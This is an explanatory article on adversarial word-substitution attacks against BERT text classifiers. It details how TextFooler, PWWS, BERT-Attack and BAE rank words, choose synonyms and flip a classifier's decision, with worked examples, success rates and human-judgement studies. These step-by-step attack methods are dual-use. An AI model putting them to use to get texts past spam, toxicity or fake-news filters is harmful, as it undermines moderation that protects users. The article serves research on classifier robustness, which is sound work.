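# Adversarial text attacks on BERT classifiers: common real-world failures or rare edge cases?

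## BERT classifiers, adversarial text and the question in dispute

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and genuine mail, toxic and harmless comments, or favourable and hostile reviews. Many text classifiers run on BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018. An adversarial text attack is a program that alters a text bit by bit until the classifier puts it in the wrong class. In published tests, such attacks often succeed most of the time. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, an attack that swaps a few words for supposed synonyms. TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on a standard collection of film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Some researchers take results like this as evidence of a weakness that should worry anyone who relies on such a classifier, while others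 think they mostly reflect the test conditions.

### How BERT sorts a text into classes

BERT is short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and an encoder is a transformer that turns text into lists of numbers instead of generating more text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the network in two steps. The first, pre-training, used about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a corpus of books. They picked 15% of the positions at random, hid most of the words there and trained the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labels, so the corpus can be very large. Pre-training teaches the network which words tend to occur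 together, but not what a moderator means by "toxic".

Fine-tuning supplies that. Someone collects texts that people have already labelled, adds one small layer to the pre-trained network, and trains the whole thing to reproduce the labels. The mechanics are simple enough to follow through. BERT breaks a text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special marker in front that stands for no word at all. Each layer recomputes the numbers at every position in the light of all the other positions, and after the last layer the numbers at the marker's position serve as a summary of the text. In the smaller of the two original models there are twelve layers, and the summary is a list of 768 numbers. The new layer holds 768 weights for each class. It multiplies the summary by those weights, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives one raw score *z* per class. The softmax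 function then turns the raw scores for all *K* classes into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ) + … + exp(*z*_K)]

With two classes, this adds 1,536 new weights to some 110 million existing ones, and fine-tuning adjusts them all. Devlin and colleagues report that reproducing any result in their paper takes an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors, starting from the pre-trained model.

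A filter has to turn the classifier's probabilities into a decision. If the raw scores for "toxic" and "harmless" are 2 and 1, the softmax gives 73% and 27%, and the usual rule is to pick the larger. Whoever runs the filter can choose another cut-off, such as removing a comment only when the probability of "toxic" exceeds 90%. Under either rule, a small change in probability can reverse the decision. With the 90% cut-off, a comment at 91% is removed and one at 89% stays up. An attack can therefore succeed by moving the probability just past the cut-off, without making the classifier confident of the wrong answer. An attacker who can see the probability can also tell whether each trial change moves it in the right direction.

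BERT is old for this field, and large generative models can also classify text, but BERT remains in use because it is fast and good enough. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) concludes that fine-tuned encoders are the default choice for production systems with a fixed set of labels. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a self-published handbook for practitioners, Roitman (2026) puts specialised models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision and large generative ones typically at half a second to five seconds. For many operators that screen millions of emails for spam, that difference is enough reason to choose the specialised model.

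### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while its correct label stays the same. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers showed in 2013 that a change to a photograph too slight for anyone to notice could change a neural network's answer. The stock illustration, which TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reproduces, is a picture of a pig that a classifier labels as an airliner after the change. (TextAttack is an open-source library of text attacks, and NLP stands for natural language processing.)

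Text has no real counterpart to this, because two different strings of words are never indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The right answer for the photograph must still be "pig" because nobody can see the change. With a text, something else has to guarantee that the right answer stays the same. If the new wording changes the right answer, a classifier that gives the new answer has made no error. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the early work, already objected that few attacks ensured that the right answer stayed the same.

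Some writers use the term more broadly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including one written from scratch. A new message that a spammer writes to get past a filter fits this definition but not the narrow one, which requires an original to alter. Most research on text attacks uses the narrow definition, which matters a good deal for whether the research describes what spammers do.

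The best-studied attacks use programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. Morris and colleagues show a one-line film review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", for which BERT's verdict flips when "film" becomes "films". That edit gives no apparent reason to classify the review differently.

Some alterations keep a text's correct label but change its meaning. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack on a BERT model that sorts news stories by topic. In one story, the program replaced "Congress" with "Senate" and "final" with "ultimate". Readers would presumably file both versions under the same topic, so the alteration is label-preserving, meaning that people still give the altered text the original's correct class. It is not meaning-preserving, because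 people would not judge the two texts to say the same thing. The Senate is one chamber of Congress, and a news story that confuses them is wrong. Preserving meaning is normally the stricter requirement, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### How researchers score an attack

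Studies commonly report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a change that makes the model misclassify the input. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy once every successful change has been applied.

TextAttack's documentation works through a small case, with an attack that introduces typos and an older kind of neural network as the target. The network classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly, for an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack left the other 43 alone, since the network had them wrong already. Of the 157 it flipped 128, and 29 survived. The attack success rate is 128 out of 157, or 81.5%. After-attack accuracy is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. Because the attack only ever works on inputs that the model had right, each measure follows from the other once the original accuracy is known:

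attack success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy

TextFooler's success rate against BERT on film reviews is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%. Out of 1,000 reviews, BERT classifies 860 correctly before the attack, which then flips 745 of them and leaves 115 correct. The 74.5-point drop in accuracy understates the success rate because it divides by all 1,000 reviews instead of those 860. Subtracting 11.5 from 100 overstates it because this counts the 140 reviews that BERT got wrong without any attack as successes.

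Both measures depend on the altered text keeping the original's true label. In an automatic evaluation, a program decides whether the altered text is close enough to the original, and the original's label is carried over. If the program accepts a change that turns praise into abuse, and BERT changes its classification of the review from positive to negative, the evaluation counts a successful attack and a loss of accuracy, even though the new classification is correct.

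### Three meanings of "common"

Someone who reads that an attack succeeds 86.6% of the time will naturally conclude that the failure is common. There are at least three things this could mean:

- (a) Most inputs have some altered version that fools the model.
- (b) Ordinary writing often triggers the failure, with nobody trying.
- (c) Real adversaries, people who want to get past a classifier, often produce such texts.

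An attack success rate is evidence only about (a). It measures how often a search finds a failure, not how hard the search was or how rare such failures are. TextFooler sent BERT an average of 166 queries (requests to classify a trial text) for each film review, and those reviews average 20 words. Suppose that every review had a thousand near-equivalent wordings and that a classifier got 999 of them right. An attack that tried them all would score 100%, but a reviewer who chose one of the wordings at random would trigger the failure once in a thousand times. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about images. The standard robustness score estimates how likely a random input is to have a misclassified neighbour within a set distance, not how likely the input itself is to be misclassified.

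Even as a measure of (a), the success rate can be too low, because a search that stops too early misses versions that exist. It can also be too high if the search's rules are lax enough to count versions for which the original label is no longer correct.

Evidence for (b) has to come from texts that people wrote for their own reasons, and evidence for (c) from the behaviour of people trying to evade a filter. Neither (b) nor (c) implies the other. A wording that no ordinary writer would use can still be common among spammers if they search for it or share it, and a failure that is widespread in ordinary writing doesn't require an adversary. (a) could also hold for nearly every text while evaders ignore the approach because something easier works.

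### The argument for a representative threat

Many researchers treat word-substitution attacks as a practical threat. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect them, calls word-level attacks "the primary practical threat to NLP systems" because the alternatives are weaker. Spell-checkers often catch typos, and rewriting whole sentences seldom works and tends to lose the meaning. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) warns more generally of a significant security threat to applications such as spam and malware detection.

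To get from a success rate in a test to a conclusion of that kind takes three premises:

1. The altered text is still the same message.
2. Such texts occur in use, by accident or by design.
3. The resulting errors fall where they do harm.

All three premises must hold for the same classifier and the same texts. If good synonym substitutions exist for film reviews, and people are determined to evade spam filters, there is a threat only if good substitutions also work on spam. Sceptics have denied each premise.

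Jin and colleagues split the claim that the message stays the same into three requirements: people should give the altered text the same label, judge it to mean the same, and find it natural and grammatical. Sceptics reply that many of the "synonyms" differ in meaning from the words they replace. In one case that Morris and colleagues quote, TextFooler changed a review's praise for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which is understandable given the new wording. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing attacks are "impractical in real-world scenarios where humans are involved".

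How much this weakens the argument depends on who reads the text. A student with a plagiarised essay has to fool both the plagiarism checker and a teacher, so clumsy grammar would reveal the cheating. The essay has to meet the condition of non-suspicion, meaning that readers do not suspect the text has been altered. Morris and colleagues contrast this with people who download a pirated document. These readers know that someone has tampered with it and do not care, as long as they can still read it.

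The premise about occurrence covers both accidental failures (b) and deliberate attacks (c). The sceptic says that ordinary writers don't search for wordings that fool a classifier, so the existence of such a wording gives little reason to expect that anyone will stumble on it. Gilmer and colleagues make the fullest case about deliberate attacks, though they wrote mainly about images and about papers that propose defences. They accused those papers of studying "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. They do name real adversaries, including spammers, malware authors and "content trolls" who want any objectionable post to stay up. But these people can start from any text and make large, obvious changes, just as someone who wants a self-driving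 car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, apply the complaint to text. They want security research to start from real attackers' goals, and they argue that a simple method with a few heuristic rules simulates such attackers better. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In TextFooler's, the attacker can query the classifier repeatedly and see a confidence score each time, but a filter's operator need not allow either. A defender of the argument can grant most of this and still say that spammers have every motive to try rewording, by hand if not by program.

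Accuracy counts every error alike, whatever harm it does. Much of the testing has used film reviews, where neither kind of error harms anyone, so Chen and colleagues ask for tests on security tasks. For a filter, what matters is usually recall, the share of harmful texts it catches, and after-attack accuracy does not determine it. If half of 1,000 comments are toxic and an attack leaves accuracy at 20%, the filter classifies 200 comments correctly. It catches 40% of the toxic comments if all 200 are toxic, and none if all 200 are harmless.

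Jin and colleagues attacked fake-news classifiers and found it easy to make a real article register as fake, but much harder to make a fake one register as real. A sceptic can cite this as a case where the errors seem to be mostly of the less dangerous kind, since propagandists control only their own articles and need those to pass as real. But if ordinary writing triggers the failure by accident, it also affects honest journalists, who are harmed when their articles are wrongly marked as fake.

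## How TextFooler finds a misclassified text

In the threat model of Jin and colleagues, the attacker gets a confidence score back with every query but doesn't know the classifier's architecture, weights or training data. An attacker who had the weights could calculate directly how much each word raises or lowers that score. TextFooler has to find this out by trial and error, which is why it needs so many queries.

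### Ranking the words

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier and records how far the confidence in the correct class falls. Call the text *X*, the correct class *Y*, and the classifier's confidence in that class *F*_Y. If the classifier still answers *Y* without the word *w*, the importance score of *w* is simply the fall in confidence:

importance of *w* = *F*_Y(*X*) − *F*_Y(*X* without *w*)

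If the deletion alone changes the answer to another class *Z*, the score also includes the rise in confidence in *Z*:

importance of *w* = [*F*_Y(*X*) − *F*_Y(*X* without *w*)] + [*F*_Z(*X* without *w*) − *F*_Z(*X*)]

With only two classes, one class gains whatever confidence the other loses, so the two brackets are equal and the score is double the fall. The doubling doesn't change the order of the words, because a deletion that takes confidence below 50% causes a bigger fall than any deletion that doesn't. The extra bracket can change the order only in tasks with three or more classes, such as sorting news by topic.

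TextFooler sorts the words by score and then drops the stop words, common function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them often breaks the grammar. The stop-word list in TextAttack's version, which its developers took from the public code, also contains "not", "no" and "never". This prevents some of the most obvious reversals of meaning, but "hardly" is missing from the list. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT went from 83.9% confident that the review was negative to 99.8% confident that it was positive.

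The paper describes deleting the word, but the public code replaces it with a placeholder for an unknown word. When a user asked about this on GitHub, the person who answered had tried both methods and found the difference "not obvious".

### Choosing a replacement

The candidates come from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that places a word in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. Ordinary word vectors reflect which words appear in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can end up as neighbours. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, a version that other researchers had adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

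cosine similarity of *u* and *v* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two word vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each word it tries to replace, TextFooler collects the 50 nearest words whose cosine similarity to that word exceeds a threshold, which Jin and colleagues set at 0.7. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so "moving" has the same neighbours in "a moving film" as in "a moving van".

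A part-of-speech filter then removes candidates of a different grammatical type, so that a noun doesn't replace an adjective. The next check is the only one that takes the surrounding words into account. TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the text and encodes the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate neural network that turns a sentence into a vector. If the two vectors are not similar enough, TextFooler drops the candidate. The encoder's scores are a reasonable but imperfect measure of similarity, correlating with human ratings at 0.78 on a standard test, according to Morris and colleagues.

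TextFooler then queries the classifier with each remaining candidate substituted into the text. If any of them changes the predicted class, it picks the one whose text is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers confidence in the correct class, or the original word if none lowers it, and moves on to the next word in the ranking without undoing earlier replacements. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

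This makes the search greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time without looking ahead. It also means similarity decides between candidates only at the last step. At every earlier step, the search chooses a poor synonym that changes the score over a perfect one that doesn't, as long as the poor one passes the filters.

### A worked example

The scores, similarities and candidate words in this example are invented. A classifier labels the review "the plot is slow at first, but a superb cast turns it into a moving and funny film" positive with 97% confidence. TextFooler deletes each of the 18 words in turn. Without "superb", confidence in "positive" drops to 41% and the label changes to "negative", so the importance score is the drop for "positive" plus the rise for "negative", or (0.97 − 0.41) + (0.59 − 0.03) = 1.12. Without "moving", confidence in "positive" drops to 82%,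 for a score of 0.15, and without "funny" it drops to 88%, for a score of 0.09. Deleting "slow" raises it to 98%, for a score of −0.01. The other words barely matter, and ten of them are stop words, which TextFooler doesn't replace.

"Superb" comes first in the ranking. The part-of-speech filter removes "superbly" and the sentence check removes "deluxe", leaving, say, four candidates. The table shows these four, then the four for "moving", the next word in the ranking.

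| Word replaced | Candidate | Similarity to the original review | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | excellent | 0.98 | 95% |
| superb | magnificent | 0.97 | 93% |
| superb | terrific | 0.97 | 91% |
| superb | grandiose | 0.93 | 64% |
| moving | touching | 0.92 | 60% |
| moving | stirring | 0.92 | 57% |
| moving | shifting | 0.90 | 38% |
| moving | roving | 0.89 | 29% |

None of the replacements for "superb" changes the classifier's label, so TextFooler keeps "grandiose", which lowers confidence in the positive label the most. "Excellent" is a much better synonym, but it barely changes the confidence. With "grandiose" in place, two candidates for "moving" bring confidence below 50%. "Roving" would lower it more, but TextFooler picks "shifting" because that text is closer to the original, and the search ends after 27 queries. The review now reads "the plot is slow at first,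 but a grandiose cast turns it into a shifting and funny film", and the classifier calls it negative with 62% confidence. Most readers would probably still call it positive, but the English is odd, and "shifting" is a synonym for the wrong sense of "moving". TextFooler also never checks whether replacing only "moving" with "shifting" would have been enough.

A classifier that returned only "positive" or "negative" would have given this search almost no useful information. Deleting any word except "superb" would have left the label unchanged, as would each of the four replacements for "superb". Some attacks need only the label, but they work in the opposite direction. They start with a heavily altered text that the classifier already gets wrong and move it back towards the original for as long as it stays misclassified.

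### What the released code does differently

Jin and colleagues give the word-similarity threshold as 0.7 in both their 2019 preprint and the version published in 2020. But according to a comment in TextAttack's code, the released TextFooler code and some empirical results show that the real threshold was 0.5. Morris and colleagues also give 0.5, as do Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. These three sources are hardly independent, since Morris and several of his co-authors built TextAttack, and Hauser and colleagues ran their attacks with it. Still, the released code is good evidence of the threshold used, so 0.5 is probably the setting behind the published results.

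Lowering the minimum cosine from 0.7 to 0.5 considerably widens the angle allowed between two word vectors, from about 46 degrees to 60. The list holds at most 50 words either way, but at 0.5 it can include words that the stated threshold of 0.7 would exclude.

According to TextAttack's comments, the sentence check also contains a mistake, but this one made the check much stricter than it would have been with the usual formula. That formula for angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. A minimum of 0.5 would allow any angle up to 90 degrees, which is a very weak restriction. The released code leaves out the division by π, so the condition becomes 1 − θ ≥ 0.5. This allows only half a radian, or about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.878.

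The check has other weaknesses. In TextAttack's implementation, which aims to reproduce the original TextFooler, the encoder processes only a 15-word window of the text, and TextFooler skips the check for texts shorter than that. The check also compares each new version of the text with the previous one, not with the original, so a text can pass at every step and still drift far from it. This may well explain why, on news stories, the finished texts of Jin and colleagues had an average similarity of only 0.57 to the originals, although each single replacement had to reach 0.878.

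Jin and colleagues switched off the sentence check to test its effect. Without it, BERT's after-attack accuracy on short film reviews fell further, from 11.5% to 6.2%, and TextFooler made more irrelevant substitutions. In a line that calls the faces in a computer-animated film "very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off. On pairs of very short sentences, switching the check off made almost no difference (4.0% against 3.6%). Jin and colleagues attribute this to the encoder being less sensitive to changes in short texts. The result would also be much the same if the code skipped most of those texts anyway.

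### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately for each task and attacked 1,000 examples from each test set. The first five rows of the table are classification tasks. In the sixth, SNLI, the model has to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. TextFooler alters only the second sentence. The success rates are calculated from the two accuracies.

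| Test set | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News by topic (AG's News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
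| Fake or real news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 |

(For Yelp, the paper's running text gives 95.6% and 6.8% instead, which changes nothing of substance.)

A small percentage of changed words can still mean many replacements in a long text. Changing 16.7% of a 20-word film review replaces about three words, which a reader might or might not notice. Changing 11.7% of an 885-word news article replaces roughly a hundred. An attacker who wanted to get an article past a fake-news filter this way would have to accept about a hundred replacements that no person had checked.

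For a short film review, TextFooler uses about 20 queries on deleting words and the remaining 145 or so on testing candidate replacements, or nearly 50 for each of three words. Longer texts need more queries for both steps. Across the five classification tasks, the attack uses between five and a little over eight queries per word of text, so the total grows roughly in line with length.

On every classification task, BERT stayed more accurate under attack than the two older kinds of network that Jin and colleagues also tested. On the long film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of one older network from 89.2% to 0%. Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step, since replacing randomly chosen words lowered accuracy far less.

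Because TextFooler stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, the classifier often has low confidence in its wrong answer. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly selected attempts on film reviews, nine of which succeeded. In seven of the nine, BERT's confidence in the wrong class was below 66%, although in six of those seven it had been more than 99% confident in the right class before the attack. An operator who acted only on high-confidence answers would treat many of these texts as doubtful.

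### The authors' own check with human judges

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered SNLI examples, with two judges for each task. The judges were native English speakers with a university-level education who had passed a trial batch.

The judges rated grammar on a scale from 1 to 5, with originals and altered texts mixed together. Film reviews averaged 4.22 for the originals and 4.01 for the altered versions, while SNLI examples averaged 4.50 and 4.27. The judges also classified the texts, and their labels for the altered and original versions agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples. They then compared each altered text with its original and called it similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

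These results look good and are the main support for the claim that TextFooler's texts keep their label and meaning. But the film-review examples came from an attack on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, not BERT. BERT is harder to fool, and TextFooler had to change slightly more of each review (16.7% of the words, against 14.9% for the LSTM). The reviews that fooled BERT are therefore probably a little worse than the ones the judges saw. No judge looked at the longer texts, where the program makes dozens of changes, or at the news stories, where it changes the largest share of words.

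The sample is also small. If 92 of 100 examples keep their label, the true rate could plausibly be between about 85% and 96%. An average similarity of 0.91 could mean that nine reviews in a hundred were judged to have a different meaning, or that the judges couldn't decide about eighteen. Later studies that asked about meaning more directly got much less favourable answers.

Jin and colleagues described the kinds of mistake TextFooler makes. In their first example, it changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Evidence can both show and testify to something, so the two words share a sense, but not the one used in this sentence. A system with one vector per word can't separate those senses. The part-of-speech filter accepts the replacement because both words are verbs, even though "testify" should be "testifies".

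Another sentence, "A man with headphones is biking", became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". The authors attribute the error to the fact that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb. TextAttack's version of the filter explicitly lets nouns and verbs replace each other, so it wouldn't catch this error either.

The last kind of error is more serious for the success rate. Suppose an SNLI pair consists of "a kid with red hat is running" and "a kid is running". The second sentence follows from the first. If TextFooler changes the second to "a girl is running", it no longer follows, because the kid could be a boy, so a model that changes its answer to "neither" is right. The same swap would be harmless in a film review. Whether a near-synonym is good enough depends on the task, but TextFooler applies the same filters to every task.

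### PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE

Three other word-level attacks appear often in research on BERT. Like TextFooler, they estimate which words matter, try replacements and stop when the classifier's answer changes. They differ mainly in where they get candidate replacements and how they try to preserve the text's meaning.

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, is slightly older than TextFooler. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took their candidates from WordNet, a large database of English that lists the synonyms of each word. For every word in the text, PWWS finds the synonym that lowers confidence in the correct class the most. Call that fall Δ*P*. It also measures the word's saliency *S*, which is the fall in confidence when an unknown word takes its place. The program then works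 through the words in order of

softmax(*S*) × Δ*P*

where the softmax runs over all the words in the text. TextFooler's ranking looks only at how much the original word matters. PWWS also takes into account whether a damaging substitute exists. In practice Δ*P* will usually dominate, because the softmax flattens the differences in saliency. A word whose removal costs 50 points of confidence gets only exp(0.5) = 1.65 times the weight of a word whose removal costs nothing.

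PWWS has no similarity check. It relies on WordNet to preserve meaning, but WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, not just the one used in the text. Its handling of named entities, such as people, places and organisations, is even riskier. PWWS can replace one with another of the same type that is common in the training texts but never appears in those of the correct class. Ren and colleagues print a successful attack on a scathing review, in which PWWS changed "i gave this movie 1/10" to "i gave this movie 7". The classifier switched from negative to positive with 90% confidence. The rest of the review is still plainly hostile, so the correct label is still negative, but PWWS nearly reversed the meaning of the most informative token in the text.

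Ren and colleagues tested PWWS only on older networks. On film reviews, it cut an LSTM's accuracy from 84.9% to 2.0% by changing about 3% of the words. On news stories, accuracy stayed above 56%.

BERT-Attack gets its candidate replacements from BERT itself. Pre-training teaches BERT to fill in hidden words, so the pre-trained network can propose words that fit a given position. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used these proposals against classifiers fine-tuned from the same network. They ranked the words much as TextFooler does, but hid each word instead of deleting it. When generating replacements, they left the word visible, because if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", the network has no basis for ranking it above "dog". The proposals tend to stay closer to the original word when it is visible. Leaving the text intact also allows a single run of the network to produce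 candidates for every position.

BERT-Attack then removes stop words from the list. For sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms, because BERT's predictions don't distinguish them from synonyms. When BERT's vocabulary splits a rare word into pieces, BERT-Attack combines proposals for the pieces and keeps the combinations with the highest probability under BERT. It also limits how many words it changes.

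On the same test samples, BERT-Attack generally lowered accuracy somewhat more than TextFooler. Fake-news accuracy fell to 15.5%, compared with 19.3% for TextFooler, and BERT-Attack changed only 1.1% of the words instead of 11.7%, or around ten words per article instead of a hundred. It also needed only about a third of the queries. TextFooler remained more effective on the short second sentences of SNLI, where BERT has little context to use. Some of the successful attacks look like they expose real errors. In one long negative review, replacing "story" with "plot" in the phrase "to make the story more horrible" was enough to turn the verdict positive, and that swap seems unobjectionable. But Li and colleagues concede that the candidate replacements are sometimes antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it.

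BAE also uses BERT's predictions, but it hides the word first. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) designed it to avoid TextFooler's out-of-context choices. In their example, "The restaurant service was poor", a list of synonyms may offer "broke" for "poor", when the context calls for something like "terrible". However, a word can fit the context and still reverse the meaning. If BAE hides "good" in "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad". To catch such cases, BAE keeps only candidates with the right part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.8.

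BAE can also insert new words next to existing ones. Garg and Ramakrishnan's examples for "This film offers many delights and surprises" show why this might help. TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE's insertions gave "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT classified both versions as negative. With replacement alone, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy less than TextFooler did on six of seven datasets, but when it could both replace a word and insert another beside it, it lowered accuracy more on all seven.

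Hauser and colleagues ran all four attacks on the same two BERT classifiers, using the versions in TextAttack and 1,000 examples per dataset. The Yelp reviews they used were all shorter than 80 words. The table lists the main constraints and the settings they report.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Main constraints | Success rate, AG's News | Success rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted word vectors | word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
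| PWWS | WordNet synonyms, plus names of the same type | none | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions from BERT with the word visible | sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 50 predictions from BERT with the word hidden | sentence similarity at least 0.936 | 14.3% | 31.5% |

TextFooler's figures are close to those that Jin and colleagues published, so the original result is at least reproducible. BERT-Attack and BAE both draw on BERT's predictions, but BAE succeeds much less often, most likely because its minimum sentence similarity was set to 0.936, which excludes a great deal. BERT-Attack's minimum was 0.2, which excludes almost nothing. BAE's own paper used a less strict minimum of 0.8.

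TextFooler's results can also differ greatly between studies. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran it on short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 30.7%, a success rate of 64%, compared with 86.6% in the original paper. They required a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 in their experiments, and their altered reviews had an average similarity of 0.90 to the unaltered ones, compared with 0.65 in the original paper.

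## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning and look natural

In Jin and colleagues' study, human judges found that film reviews altered by TextFooler nearly always kept their label and meaning. Larger studies of TextFooler have since found similar results for labels but much worse results for meaning.

### Four constraints on an altered text

Morris and colleagues group the constraints that an attacker might place on an altered text into four types. They illustrate each type with a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

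| Constraint | What it requires | A line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The changes add no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The spelling stays close to the original, character by character | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Readers do not suspect an alteration | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

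The line with "gonna" keeps the meaning, but the word was first recorded in 1806, so a reader who knows Shakespeare would suspect that someone had tampered with the line. Non-suspicion also depends on the setting, since a clumsy sentence that nobody would notice in a young child's homework would stand out in an academic paper. Overlap matters mainly for attacks that misspell words. A program can measure it exactly, but testing the other three properly takes human readers.

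None of the four constraints concerns the label. Attack designers usually assume that a text that keeps its meaning also keeps its correct label, and researchers use "valid" for either property. Dyrmishi and colleagues call an altered text valid if people assign it the same class as the original. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if people accept every replacement as keeping the meaning. TextFooler's texts are valid 85.9% of the time by the label standard and about 4% of the time by the meaning standard.

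Both figures could be right. In a favourable review that Morris and colleagues quote, TextFooler changed "he makes language sexy" to "he assumes language sultry". Most readers would still guess the reviewer liked the film, but few would say the two phrases mean the same thing.

Only the label matters when deciding whether a classifier has made an error, but someone trying to get a particular message past a filter also needs the text to keep its meaning. A scam email that no longer tells the victim where to send the money is useless to the scammer, even if readers can still recognize it as a scam.

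### Whether people still give the original label

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, which other developers had trained on three collections of film and business reviews. Each of the 378 participants read five altered texts and five unrelated originals of at most 50 words, one at a time. They labelled each text positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later in the questionnaire, they saw altered texts beside their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the altered texts kept the original meaning. The papers that introduced TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE used two or three judges each.

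| Texts | Labelled correctly | Meaning kept (1 to 4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Originals | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

The participants mislabelled about 11% of the originals, so TextFooler's alterations seem to account for only about three points of error. The difference was not statistically significant, but there could still be one, since the TextFooler figure is based on 192 judgements and has a margin of error of about five points either way. Still, most of TextFooler's successes on reviews look like real errors by the classifier. This is the study's best evidence for taking the attack seriously, and it is in line with the 92% agreement on film reviews that Jin and colleagues reported.

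The result for BAE is very different, with people choosing the correct label in 55.4% of judgements, when guessing between the two classes would give 50%. In the other 44.6%, they agreed with the classifier's new answer. The usual attack success rate counts all of these texts as classifier failures, although BAE had probably changed what many of the reviews said. People also chose the correct label 55.4% of the time for CLARE, another attack that takes its words from a language model. Such words tend to fit the sentence even when they reverse its meaning, which may also be why BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than TextFooler's.

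Most reviews contain several words that express the same opinion, so one bad substitute seldom changes the review's correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only reviews, so their result for TextFooler can't be extended to tasks where a single word may determine the answer, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

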